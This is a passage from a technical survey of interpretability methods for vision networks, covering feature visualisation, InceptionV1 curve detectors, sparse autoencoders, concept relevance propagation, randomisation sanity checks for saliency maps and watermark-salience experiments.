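Even for the edge detector, the optimised image doesn't show how much each pixel contributes to the activation. If the three weights in the right column were 2.8, 0.1 and 0.1 instead of 1, 1 and 1, the optimised image would look the same and the activation would still be 3.2, but almost all of the column's contribution would come from one pixel. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) proves more generally that knowing which images give a unit its highest and lowest activations, and what those activations are,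 isn't enough to reliably predict its activations for other images, even when the unit is just a weighted sum of two or more inputs plus a constant.

Researchers have also shown that someone with access to a network can make the images optimised to activate its units show anything. They added a small classifier to InceptionV1 that distinguished photographs from synthetic images with 99.49% accuracy. They then wired the last layer so that its units responded normally to photographs but followed a different signal when the input looked synthetic. The optimised images could then show an unrelated class or the Mona Lisa, while the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A second technique, which needs no classifier, made the optimised images for all 512 units in an intermediate layer of a ResNet-50 almost identical without changing the network's accuracy.

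The test on an unmodified InceptionV1 matters more, because few people will encounter a sabotaged network. Geirhos and colleagues optimised images to activate the units that stand for classes, then compared the activations these images caused in each layer with those caused by photographs. Through the first two thirds of the layers, the activations from an optimised "cat" image were no more similar to those from cat photographs than the activations from photographs of other classes were, so the optimised image excited the cat unit by a largely different path through the network.

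This is a serious problem for pictures of last-layer units. I expect it to be smaller for early units, because the routes could diverge in only a few layers, but the test did not cover them. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using optimised images to form hypotheses rather than to confirm them.

### The curve detectors of InceptionV1

The most complete historical evidence of what an early feature responds to combines most of these methods. Cammarata and colleagues examined ten units in mixed3b, an early layer of InceptionV1. Olah and colleagues describe these units as responding to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, each unit at its own orientation. Much of the detailed work focused on one unit, 3b:379.

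Optimised images for these units always showed curves, even when the researchers added a term that rewarded variety. To study activations below the maximum, Cammarata and colleagues sampled photographs from the whole range of 3b:379's activations. Cammarata sorted more than 800 of them by hand without seeing the activations. Strong activations went with clear curves at the right orientation, and weaker ones with curves that were too flat or slightly rotated. The sums before the ReLU were most negative for curves rotated more than 45 degrees from the right orientation.

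The unit was active in only 11% of cases, mostly weakly. Curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total when each activation level was weighted by its contribution to the unit's average output. The researchers attributed the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that made the unit misfire. Some of the "unrelated" images did contain faint curves that Cammarata had missed, but 45% is a lot to explain this way.

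To check that the feature wasn't responding to clocks, researchers traced its activation back one layer. Each unit in that layer contributes exactly its activation times a weight to the feature's value before the ReLU. For each photograph, the researchers then optimised an image to excite those units in proportion to their contributions. The resulting drawings of the lines that had mattered showed curves. This check shares some of the weaknesses of optimised images, so it isn't fully independent of the first piece of evidence.

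Tuning curves, a standard tool in visual neuroscience, avoid both problems. The experimenter varies one property of a stimulus and plots the response. When Cammarata and colleagues rotated photographs that excited one detector, that detector's activation fell and the activation of the detector for the next orientation rose. They also drew artificial curves with chosen orientations and curvatures. The best of these drawings raised the activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Changing the colour or brightness made little difference. Straight edges at the right orientation produced a partial response, and corners produced a stronger response as the researchers rounded them into arcs.

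This is the best evidence that the units are input-driven in the sense defined earlier, because the experimenter changed only the curve. Each curve was drawn on a plain background, so no other object, such as a clock, could explain the response.

The weights also indicate that these units detect curves. Olah and colleagues found that an earlier, cruder curve detector connects to a mixed3b detector through a 5 × 5 grid of weights, with the strong positive ones arranged along a curve. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) used what they had learned to set a network's weights by hand, and its units approximated the trained network's curve detectors across a range of radii and orientations. Later units that respond to circles and spirals take input from the curve detectors, as one would expect.

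Olah and colleagues accept that some other stimulus might occasionally activate the units. The detectors are also fragile, since barely visible changes in a drawn curve could move the activation by several standard deviations. Even so, the case is strong because the methods have different weaknesses. But it took months of work on ten units, and few features have been studied as closely.

### Sparse autoencoders

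The ten detectors left gaps in the range of orientations, which Cammarata and colleagues explained partly by other units that respond to curves at two orientations. Many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to unrelated things. One unit in a later layer of InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers may therefore do better to study directions, which are weighted combinations of units, because they may have clearer meanings than single units.

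A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that searches for such directions. It takes the activations h at one position, expands them into a longer list z in which most entries are zero, and tries to rebuild h from that list:

z = ReLU(Wₑ(h − b)),  ĥ = W_d z + b′

Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σₖ |zₖ|. The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second pushes most entries of z to zero. Each entry zₖ is a candidate feature. Researchers can collect the image patches that activate it most or attribute its activation to pixels, as they would for an ordinary unit.

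*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports sparse autoencoders for five early layers, with twice as many features as h has entries in the first layer and eight times as many in mixed3b. The autoencoders revealed additional curve detectors that fill some of the gaps in the known set, and they split some polysemantic units into clearer features.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) notes that most studies of SAE features in vision models focus on later layers rather than early ones. Vision transformers also add a new difficulty. Attention lets patches exchange information, so the evidence for an activation can be far from the patch where the activation occurs.

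In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) studied sparse autoencoder features in CLIP ViT-L/14, a transformer trained to match images with captions. They attributed each feature's activation to the input patches, mainly with a version of layer-wise relevance propagation adapted to attention. One feature, which they named "Despair", was most active on a patch of bare floor, but the method attributed that activation to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture.

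To check the attributions, the researchers inserted patches into a blank image in order of their attribution scores and measured how quickly the feature's activation recovered. It recovered much faster than when they inserted the patches where the feature was most active. This shows that the chosen patches are enough to restore the activation, but a few patches on a blank background make a strange image, and the network may process it differently from a photograph.

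Han and colleagues also inspected the first 100 features in each layer by eye. Before layer 9, few features activated away from the part of the image that drove them, and all of those belonged to the [CLS] token, the extra vector that gathers information about the whole image. By layer 22, about 14% of features activated away from what drove them. The judgements were subjective, as the researchers acknowledge, but they suggest that in this model's early layers, where a feature activates is usually a fair guide to what caused the activation.

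Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, used an SAE to extract 32,000 features from DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels. Some of the most important features for recognising a class were active everywhere except on the object, yet stopped activating when the researchers masked the object. A heatmap of such a feature would suggest that the model relied on the background, even though the feature depended on the object. Three other features were active across the whole dataset and encoded whether a patch lay at the left, right or bottom of the image. If they encode only position, no image content drives them.

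Another approach is to change the feature and see how the image changes. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) raised or lowered an SAE feature near the end of a transformer and used a decoder to turn the altered patch tokens back into a picture. For one bird feature, the images that activated it most didn't make clear whether it responded to the tail's pose, prominence or colour, but raising it turned the tail white in the decoded picture.

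To test whether altered pictures help show what a feature responds to, researchers had an AI model predict which of two new images would activate the feature more. On bird photographs with the transformer DINOv3, the predictions were right 66.3% of the time when the AI model was given top examples, 73.0% when it was also given images with low activations, and 74.8% when the altered pictures were added. The low-activation images therefore gave most of the gain. The altered pictures are also imperfect evidence, since for individual patch features the activation moved in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time.

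### What activates a feature and what makes it matter

All these methods can reveal what activates a feature, but whether the feature matters to the output depends on the later layers.

Concept relevance propagation (CRP) addresses the second question. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2023), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, run LRP backwards from a class logit, but at a chosen layer they keep only the relevance that passes through selected channels:

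Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × δⱼ × Rⱼ

This is the basic LRP rule, where zⱼ is the total input to unit j, with an added factor δⱼ that is 1 for the selected channels and 0 for the others. The backward pass then continues to the pixels, producing a map of where the image counted for or against the class through those channels.

Suppose the two-pixel network from the previous section had a second output, y₂ = 4 − h. With both pixels at 1, h is still 1.5. The map through h assigns 6 to pixel a and −3 to pixel b for the original output, y = 3h + 1, but −2 and 1 for y₂. The maps differ only because a later layer multiplies h by 3 for y and by −1 for y₂.

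Achtibat and colleagues found the same pattern in a trained VGG-16 network. Four channels responded to buttons and keys and were active in similar places on pictures of remote controls and laptops. For "remote control", the two channels for round buttons received positive relevance and a channel for keyboard keys received negative relevance. For "laptop", the signs were almost reversed. Someone who saw only the activations might have merged these channels as duplicates.

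Achtibat and colleagues propose collecting example images in which a channel is most relevant to a class, instead of those in which it is most active. For one group of channels, the images with the highest activations suggested that the channels responded to white strokes in general. The images with the highest relevance showed that the network used these channels to detect written characters, including watermarks on photographs of safes. Switching off the 20 most relevant channels showed that the watermark helped the network to recognise a safe but was not decisive.

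A user study tested whether people could tell from explanations if a classifier relied on a black border around the image. One classifier was trained to rely on the border and another was trained not to. Participants shown Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) maps and example images recognised the border's influence 89.1% of the time and correctly ruled it out 72.6% of the time. Participants shown Integrated Gradients scored 53.7% and 49.7%, close to chance, yet reported the highest confidence.

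Some methods mix the question of what activates a feature with the question of how the feature affects the output. To build their catalogue of features, Kim and colleagues sample positions in proportion to their contribution to the logits, so even an early-layer catalogue will favour what the later layers use. Šula (2026), in *Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, multiplies each SAE feature's activation by the gradient of the logit with respect to that feature, and uses the products to adjust an attention-based map. The adjusted maps scored better on faithfulness tests, and neither the activations nor the gradients were enough alone. Using the product is sensible for explaining an output, but it can be zero for a feature that the image strongly activates.

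Experiments can also mix up what drives a feature with what affects the model's output. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes blurring the regions where selected SAE features were active in an aircraft classifier. This weakened the classifier's evidence more than blurring random regions did, so the regions mattered to the output. Finding out whether those pixels also drove the features would require measuring the features again after the blur.

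## Do attribution maps change when the later layers are randomised?

A map that explains an output should depend on the later layers, because they determine how much each early feature affects that output and in which direction. In the two-pixel network, replacing the output y = 3h + 1 with y₂ = 4 − h reversed the sign of both pixels' scores. To test whether a method's maps depend on the later layers, researchers replace those layers' weights with random numbers and recompute the map. If the map stays the same, it can't show how those layers used the image.

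Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) made this a standard test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* ("saliency map" is another name for an attribution map). They randomised the output layer, then also the layer below it, and so on down to the image, computing a new map at each step. In other runs they randomised a single layer and left the rest as trained. Their largest network was Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, which they randomised in 17 blocks.

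They also shuffled the training labels instead of randomising the weights, so that a handwritten 0 might be labelled as any digit. They trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. On new images, these networks did no better than guessing. If a method gives the same map for such a network as for a properly trained one, the map doesn't show what the trained network learned about zeros.

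### Which maps changed

Gradient maps changed both when the weights were randomised and when the labels were shuffled. Maps from guided backpropagation and from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation by Grad-CAM, barely changed as the weights became random. Guided backpropagation maps did change visibly with shuffled labels, but they still gave positive scores to most of the digit.

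The original paper overstated its result when it reported that weight randomisation did not change these two methods' maps at all. Sixt and colleagues later confirmed that a bug in the code had kept the maps identical even after the randomisation reached the early layers. In their own runs, guided backpropagation still gave the same map when only the last layer was randomised.

Integrated Gradients and gradient × input gave mixed results. In maps for a photograph of a junco, the bird's outline was still visible after several blocks had been randomised. The rank correlation between the old and new maps, which measures how similarly they order the pixels, stayed high for absolute scores, so the same pixels still stood out. For signed scores, it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, so whether a pixel counted for or against the class had become arbitrary.

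Adebayo and colleagues counted Grad-CAM as passing. However, on Inception v3, the maps from Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation were among those that changed least according to one of their measures, the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch. Whether a method passes can therefore depend on the measure used.

### Why a random network can still draw the object

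Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without a model or training. Some maps looked strikingly similar to that output, and the closest matches came from guided backpropagation and its variants.

A simple network can produce such a picture. Suppose it applies the edge detector from the opening section at every position and adds up the activations. Each pixel away from the image border lies in the right-hand column of three windows, where its weight is +1, and in the left-hand column of three others, where its weight is −1. In a flat region every unit is on, with an activation of 0.2, so the weights cancel and the gradient is zero. Where brightness drops from 0.9 to 0.1, the sum before the ReLU is −2.4 + 0.2 = −2.2, so the units beside the boundary switch off. The weights no longer cancel there, so the gradient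 is 3, 3, −3 and −3 in the four columns around the boundary, and the rest of the map is blank.

These weights already form an edge detector, but random weights can have a similar effect. With random weights, flat regions get a constant value instead of zero, and boundaries stand out wherever they change which units are active. Adebayo and colleagues derived this for a single layer and only suggested that something similar happens in deep networks. *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, an earlier note by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), conjectured that low-level features dominate the maps and that the architecture strongly shapes those features before any training.

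Multiplying the gradient by the pixel value also makes maps resemble each other. If u and v are unrelated random gradients, x × u and x × v both look like the image x. The effect is strongest for handwritten digits on a black background, where the product is zero at every background pixel whatever the gradient. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, likewise found that the multiplier carries the input's structure into the map regardless of the weights.

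Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, proposed a fix. They compute gradient × input for every label and keep a pixel's score for a label only if it is positive and the highest across all labels, or negative and the lowest. In a random network with k labels, each label is equally likely to have the highest or lowest score at a pixel, so a pixel is kept with probability 1/k and the map goes almost blank. This happened when they randomised any layer of VGG-19. The fix usefully removes outlines that every label shares, but it almost guarantees that the method passes the randomisation test, so passing is little evidence that the remaining pixels are the right ones.

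### Why positive-only rules lose the later layers

The signs of the Integrated Gradients scores changed when the later layers were randomised, so the scores contained information about those layers even where the picture didn't show it. Most of that information disappears with the z⁺ rule, which passes back only positive contributions, for reasons Sixt and colleagues explain.

Under this rule, each unit divides its relevance among its inputs in shares that are never negative and add up to 1. The shares for layer l form a matrix Zₗ with one column per unit. If the vector v holds the relevance that starts at the chosen logit, the map over pixels is

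Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ × v

Suppose every layer has two units. The first sends 0.7 of its relevance to input 1 and 0.3 to input 2, and the second sends 0.4 and 0.6:

Z = [0.7 0.4; 0.3 0.6]

where the semicolon separates the rows. A map for "cat" starts with all its relevance on the first unit, and a map for "dog" starts with all of it on the second.

| Layers passed | "Cat" | "Dog" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
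| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 1 | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.3 |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) | 0.09 |
| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) | 0.027 |
| 10 | (0.571, 0.429) | (0.571, 0.429) | 0.000006 |

Each layer multiplies the gap by 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. If the layers had different shares, each would multiply the gap by its own difference, whose absolute value is less than 1 unless the two units send all their relevance to different inputs. After many layers, the two columns of the product are almost the same vector c, so the matrix is close to rank one and multiplying it by any v gives approximately a multiple of c. The choice of class and the weights of the last layers can then change only the scale of the map or reverse its sign. Programs usually rescale maps before drawing them, which removes the difference in scale.

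Sixt and colleagues prove that the columns of a product of non-negative matrices converge to a single direction as more matrices are multiplied. The result holds for matrices of any size, provided they approach a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are orthogonal. The columns can be pictured as arrows pointing into the positive quadrant. Multiplying by another non-negative matrix replaces them with positive mixtures of themselves, which lie between the old arrows, so the angle they span narrows at every step. The theorem describes an infinite sequence, but real networks have a finite number of layers, so only experiments can show how far the narrowing goes in practice.

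Negative shares prevent this convergence. For example, if the first unit sends 1.5 of its relevance to input 1 and −0.5 to input 2, and the second does the opposite, each unit's shares still add up to 1, but each layer doubles the difference in relevance. Ordinary gradients are products of matrices with entries of both signs, so they do not converge like this either. Guided backpropagation needs a separate explanation, because setting negative signals to zero makes its backward pass nonlinear. Sixt and colleagues cite an earlier theoretical analysis by Nie, Zhang and Patel, which indicates that the method tends to reconstruct the input.

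The experiments used VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network, with 200 validation images. On VGG-16, the positive-only version of LRP produced two maps for the same photograph, one for the class "Persian cat" and one for "King Charles spaniel". The maps looked the same, and after both were rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the L1 norm of their difference was 0.000371.

A further test compared each map for the correct class with a map for a random class. For the positive-only rules and guided backpropagation, the two maps were nearly identical, with an SSIM very close to 1. For the methods that did not converge, the SSIM was between 0.4 and 0.8. This comparison leaves the network intact, so it avoids most of the later objections to randomisation.

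To follow the loss layer by layer, they started the backward pass from pairs of random relevance vectors and measured the cosine similarity of the results, where 1 means the same direction. The similarity reached at least 0.99 for every method that alters the backward pass except basic LRP and DeepLIFT, although one LRP variant that gives negative shares more weight converged less on VGG-16. With the positive-only rule, the similarity typically exceeded 0.999999 even in the six-layer network.

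DeepLIFT was an exception. It tracks positive and negative relevance separately, but negative weights turn one into the other. When the researchers removed this mixing without changing the rest of the method, DeepLIFT converged as well. This is good evidence that the missing negative scores, rather than some other feature of these methods, cause the problem.

A common remedy is to use the basic rule in the final fully connected layers and the positive-leaning rules in the convolutional ones. On VGG-16, the map then changed when the weights were randomised, but mainly by making whole regions brighter or dimmer. The detail within each region still came from the earlier layers. The remedy did not solve the problem on ResNet-50, partly because its last convolutional layers work on a grid of only 7 × 7 positions, where a few layers can mix relevance across the whole image.

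### Why a faithful map should partly survive

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that the methods that did worst on the randomisation test often did well at finding regions whose blurring lowered the prediction. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP found such regions better than gradients, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients did. This held for ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0, on average over 1,000 images. They argue that the mismatch between the two tests is partly due to flaws in the randomisation test.

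The network can be written as g(φ(x)), where φ is the early part, which keeps its trained weights, and g is the later part, which is randomised. If a pixel does not affect the output of φ, it cannot affect the output of any g, because φ's output is g's only input. A faithful map must therefore give that pixel a score of zero both before and after randomisation, so the two maps will agree to some extent even when the attribution method is perfect.

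The two-pixel network is an extreme case, because both pixels affect the output only through the single hidden unit h. If randomising the output layer changes y = 3h + 1 to y = 1.2h + 1, the gradient goes from (6, −3) to (2.4, −1.2). Both gradients are correct, but they give the same map after rescaling.

A slightly larger network shows the limits of this defence. Add a second hidden unit, k = ReLU(b), and a third pixel, c, that neither hidden unit uses. With every pixel at 1 and y = 3h + k + 1, the gradient is (6, −2, 0). If randomising the output layer gives y = h + 4k + 1, the gradient becomes (2, 3, 0). The score for c must stay at zero, but the scores for a and b should change, and a method that kept them in the same proportion would be wrong.

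Binder and colleagues kept VGG-16 unchanged up to layer 12, randomised the later layers with five different seeds, and found that LRP maps kept some of their structure. The outline of a fish, the contours of fingers, and a face and hat stayed relevant, while a lake surface and grass stayed irrelevant. A map of layer 12's activations already showed much of this pattern.

Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose a random unit receives two groups with the same number of activations, and every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as any in the other. A theorem in the paper shows that the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of outweighing a positive contribution from the stronger group. So if the early layers respond strongly to the fish, randomised later layers will probably depend on the fish too.

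Skip connections, which copy activations past a layer in a ResNet and add them back afterwards, preserve even more. When the researchers randomised one layer of a ResNet-34, the 1,000 logits remained clearly correlated with their original values, because much of the signal had gone around the random layer. In an LRP map split by route, the part through the skip connection barely changed, while the weaker part through the random weights changed a great deal. The model's output had only partly changed, so a completely different map would have misrepresented the model.

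This last defence covers a single randomised layer inside the network, but not the output layer, which has no skip connection around it. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found that randomising the output layer alone reduced ImageNet accuracy to about 0.1%, which is chance level. If a map stays nearly identical after that, an unchanged decision cannot be the reason.

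The g(φ(x)) argument also doesn't explain the cat and spaniel maps. Pixels that φ ignores should still get zero attribution after randomisation, but that is no reason for two classes to weight the remaining pixels identically. Binder and colleagues are right that a faithful map should partly survive randomisation, but some maps change far too little, as Sixt and colleagues argue.

### Noise gets the best score

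Binder and colleagues' other main objection concerns how researchers measure change. The SSIM of two maps A and B includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the scores within a patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If both variances are 1 and C is negligible, the factor equals the covariance. Two maps of unrelated noise have a covariance of about zero, so they get the best possible result on the test while containing no information about the image.

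Gradients in deep ReLU networks vary so sharply from pixel to pixel that they resemble noise. Some of their good performance on the randomisation test may therefore come from this noise rather than from a real response to the weights. SSIM can't distinguish the two, so Binder and colleagues conclude that the score can be used to judge whether randomisation affected the map but shouldn't be used to rank methods.

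Cosine similarity has a different fault, which is that it can be high for smooth maps without negative scores even when they rank the pixels differently. The maps (1.0, 1.2) and (1.2, 1.0), for instance, rank their pixels in opposite orders but have a cosine similarity of 0.98. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a real case from a vision transformer with a built-in attribution map. After full randomisation, the cosine similarity was still 0.963, but the overlap between the top tenth of patches had dropped to 10.9%, close to the 10% expected by chance. From the cosine similarity alone, one would conclude that the map ignored the weights, even though the overlap suggests that nothing was left of the original ranking of the top patches.

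Sundararajan and Taly (2018) responded to the first version of the 2018 results by arguing that the researchers had dropped the signs of the scores and included pixels whose Integrated Gradients score was zero only because they matched the baseline. With signs kept and those pixels excluded, the maps for a random and a trained network were uncorrelated. Integrated Gradients scores therefore do change when the network is randomised, but the usual heatmaps show only absolute values, so a viewer still sees the same bird for both networks. Sundararajan and Taly call for more work on how people interpret the difference.

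### The choice of task

Yona and Greenfeld argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) that the images used in the 2018 tests also bias the result. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so both a trained and a random network can reasonably produce a map of it. Most ImageNet photographs have one centred object, which causes a milder form of the same problem.

They designed tasks in which the right map would highlight only part of what is in the image. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to name the addition and another to name the digit. In another, they pasted two small photographs together, such as an espresso and a baboon, and fine-tuned a ResNet-18 to label only the one from a chosen group of classes. In the examples they show, guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label,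 but highlighted both objects when the network was random. They conclude that the test gives no reason to prefer plain gradients to guided backpropagation.

Yona and Greenfeld's experiments refute the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model, but they don't show that it can explain why a network predicted one class rather than another. The experiments compared whole networks, using tasks chosen so that the early layers of a trained network would differ from those of an untrained one. A method that depends only on early layers could therefore pass the test. If training makes the early layers respond to circles and not to digits, the map will show circles without using any information from the output layer.

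### Tests since 2024

Smooth MPRT (Model Parameter Randomisation Test), one of two revisions of the test by Hedström and colleagues, averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing, to reduce the effect of noise. This averaging made Gradient and SmoothGrad maps look more alike before and after randomisation, but barely affected the results for guided backpropagation and the positive-only version of LRP. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only a little, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so noise explains some of the original differences but evidently not most of them.

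Efficient MPRT drops the comparison between maps. It sorts the scores in each map into 100 bins, computes the entropy ξ of the resulting histogram, and reports the relative rise after full randomisation:

(ξ(random) − ξ(trained)) / ξ(trained)

Efficient MPRT is based on the idea that a random network's output is less certain, so its map should be more disordered. It ranked guided backpropagation above the gradient and SmoothGrad, reversing the 2018 order. No method was best on every task, and in some settings a map of random numbers still ranked above Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or one version of LRP. The score is also based on a histogram of the map's values, which leaves out where the pixels are, so it can't detect that the same outline is still in the same place. On a separate reliability scale from 0 to 1, Efficient MPRT scored between 0.55 and 0.74 across settings, a modest improvement on the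 original test's 0.52 to 0.69.

The order of randomisation mattered more to the question of early versus later layers. When Hedström and colleagues started with the layer nearest the image, accuracy fell just as quickly as when they started at the output, but every method's maps changed more. The difference was most noticeable for guided backpropagation and positive-only LRP, whose maps had seemed almost unaffected when randomisation started at the output. All ten methods' maps changed to some degree, so all ten methods passed by Binder and colleagues' yes-or-no standard.

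Researchers still run the test in several forms. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists randomising the whole network, single layers, or successive layers from either end. These versions answer different questions, and a pass on one need not carry over to another:

- *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) tests a method that searches for a mask of sufficient pixels, and whose maps can look like edge drawings. After randomising the entire network, its masks for 100 ImageNet images had a correlation of 0.278 with the originals, and the selected regions had an overlap of only 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1. So a map can resemble edges and still depend on learned weights, though this version of the test can't locate the layers responsible.
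- *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomises ten layers chosen at random and reports one minus the absolute correlation. A map that reversed every sign would count as unchanged.
- *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' criticism, and uses rank correlation of absolute scores together with a comparison of edge directions. Rank correlation has the same weakness for noise, as Hedström and colleagues point out.
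- *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomises only the last three feed-forward layers of VGG-16, which does isolate the later layers, and treats the result as one diagnostic among others.

### Reading a result layer by layer

Maps from guided backpropagation and positive-only LRP depend on the trained early layers, so they change when randomisation starts from the image end and when a task reshapes those layers. They depend very little on the last layers, so they hardly differ between classes. Someone who reads such a map as the reason for a "cat" label is mostly seeing where the early layers responded strongly.

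That may be enough for some purposes, such as the Alzheimer's brain scans that Sixt and colleagues mention, where local, low-level features predict the disease and the image contains little conflicting evidence. It isn't enough when a photograph contains both a cat and a dog, or when the question is whether a feature counted for or against the label.

A change in the map shows only that the scores depend on the randomised weights, and that dependence could be as useless as noise. Sarpong and Commey therefore call these checks necessary but not sufficient.

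A map of what activated an early unit, by contrast, should stay exactly the same when later layers are randomised, because those layers can't change the unit's activation in a feedforward network. If the map does change, the method has mixed in how the output uses the unit. A test of such a map should instead randomise the unit's own weights and those of the layers below it.

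## Do the maps show what the model uses, or what stands out in the picture?

A map can depend on the trained weights and still highlight the wrong pixels. Bright or sharp-edged parts of a photograph often matter to a classifier, so a method that always highlighted them would look right much of the time. To detect such a method, researchers need a conspicuous object that one model relies on and another doesn't.

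In a well-known success for LRP, researchers in 2019 applied it to a classifier that distinguished horses from cars, and the map highlighted a photographer's watermark. The watermark was more common in one class, so the researchers credited LRP with exposing a shortcut. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether the map would have looked different if the watermark had been irrelevant.

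### A watermark that only sometimes matters

The researchers made three datasets from 9,600 photographs, half of cats and half of dogs. In the class-linked dataset, a pale, translucent logo covered the upper part of 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs. In the balanced dataset, the logo appeared on half of each class, so it carried no information about the label. The third dataset had no logos. They trained 25 small convolutional networks on each dataset.

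The table gives each group's AUROC, which is the probability that a network ranks a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture.

| Watermark in training | Tested on class-linked | Tested on balanced | Tested on none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-linked | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The class-linked networks' score fell from 0.92 to 0.79 once the watermark stopped predicting the label, so they relied on it. The balanced networks did equally well with or without the watermark.

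The researchers then computed maps for the same test pictures with and without the watermark. They took the absolute value of every score and divided the average over the watermark's pixels by the average over the whole picture. A ratio of 1 means the watermark's area scored the same, on average, as the whole picture. They tested deconvolution, two versions of LRP, Integrated Gradients, and Gradient SHAP, which is related to Integrated Gradients but uses random sampling. For comparison, they treated the output of an edge filter as if it were an attribution map.

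| Method | Ratio, class-linked | Ratio, balanced | Ratio, none | Variation explained by presence | Variation explained by class link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 45% | 2% |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 64% | 2% |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 63% | 2% |
| LRP-ε | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 67% | 3% |
| LRP-αβ | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 54% | 3% |
| Edge filter | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 39% | 0% |

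The ratios are for watermarked pictures. Without the watermark, the same area had a ratio of 1.0 to 1.2. The last two columns give R², the share of the variation in the ratio that a factor accounts for. The presence of a watermark explained at least 45% for every attribution method, while whether it had been class-linked or balanced in training explained at most 3%. The difference between class-linked and balanced training was in the right direction and statistically significant, but too small for anyone to detect by looking at a single map. Placing the watermark at random positions gave similar results.

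If a watermark has a fixed place, its absence should matter too, because it suggests a cat. Clark and colleagues therefore expected that, for the class-linked networks, a method that tracks information would assign importance to that area whether or not the watermark was there, but none of the methods did.

### Did the credit follow the output?

Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mostly reflect low-level properties of the picture and depend little on the model. The evidence is very strong that a highlighted watermark doesn't mean the model treats it as a sign of the class. The evidence that the maps depend little on the model is weaker, for two reasons.

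The watermark affected even networks trained without it. Their AUROC fell from 0.90 on clean pictures to 0.87 on the balanced set and 0.85 on the class-linked set. The watermark therefore changed their outputs, probably by making dogs look less like dogs, so a faithful map should give it some credit. These networks' maps also had the highest ratios, and Clark and colleagues accept that the watermark's novelty may have contributed. A direct check would be to remove the watermark from each picture and compare the change in the logit with the credit the map gives the watermark.

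The other reason is that absolute values hide cancellation. If some watermark pixels raise the output and others lower it by the same amount, the watermark as a whole has no effect, but its ratio can still be high.

The results from the balanced networks are harder to dismiss. The watermark barely affected these networks' accuracy, yet four of the five methods gave its pixels about 1.7 times the average credit, the same as the edge filter did.

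An experiment with inverted colours helps to separate the effect of high pixel values from that of sharp edges. The researchers stored every picture with 1 for black and 0 for white, then trained new networks, which were about as accurate as before. Inverting the colours gave the pale watermark lower pixel values but left its edges just as sharp. With Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, the watermark now lowered the area's ratio instead of raising it. Integrated Gradients behaved the same way, except that networks trained without watermarks showed no clear shift. All three methods multiply by the pixel's value when the baseline is zero, so they give little credit to pixels stored as numbers near zero. For these methods, whether the watermark stood out therefore depended on how the colours were stored. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave the watermarked area extra credit, which suggests that they respond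 more to edges.

Clark and colleagues got a similar result when they changed the brightness of whole images. They used 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, stored as separate channels for hue, lightness and saturation. They darkened half of the animals and lightened half of the vehicles in the class-linked version, and darkened a quarter of each class and lightened another quarter in the balanced version. Networks trained on the class-linked version relied heavily on brightness, and their AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 on the balanced version.

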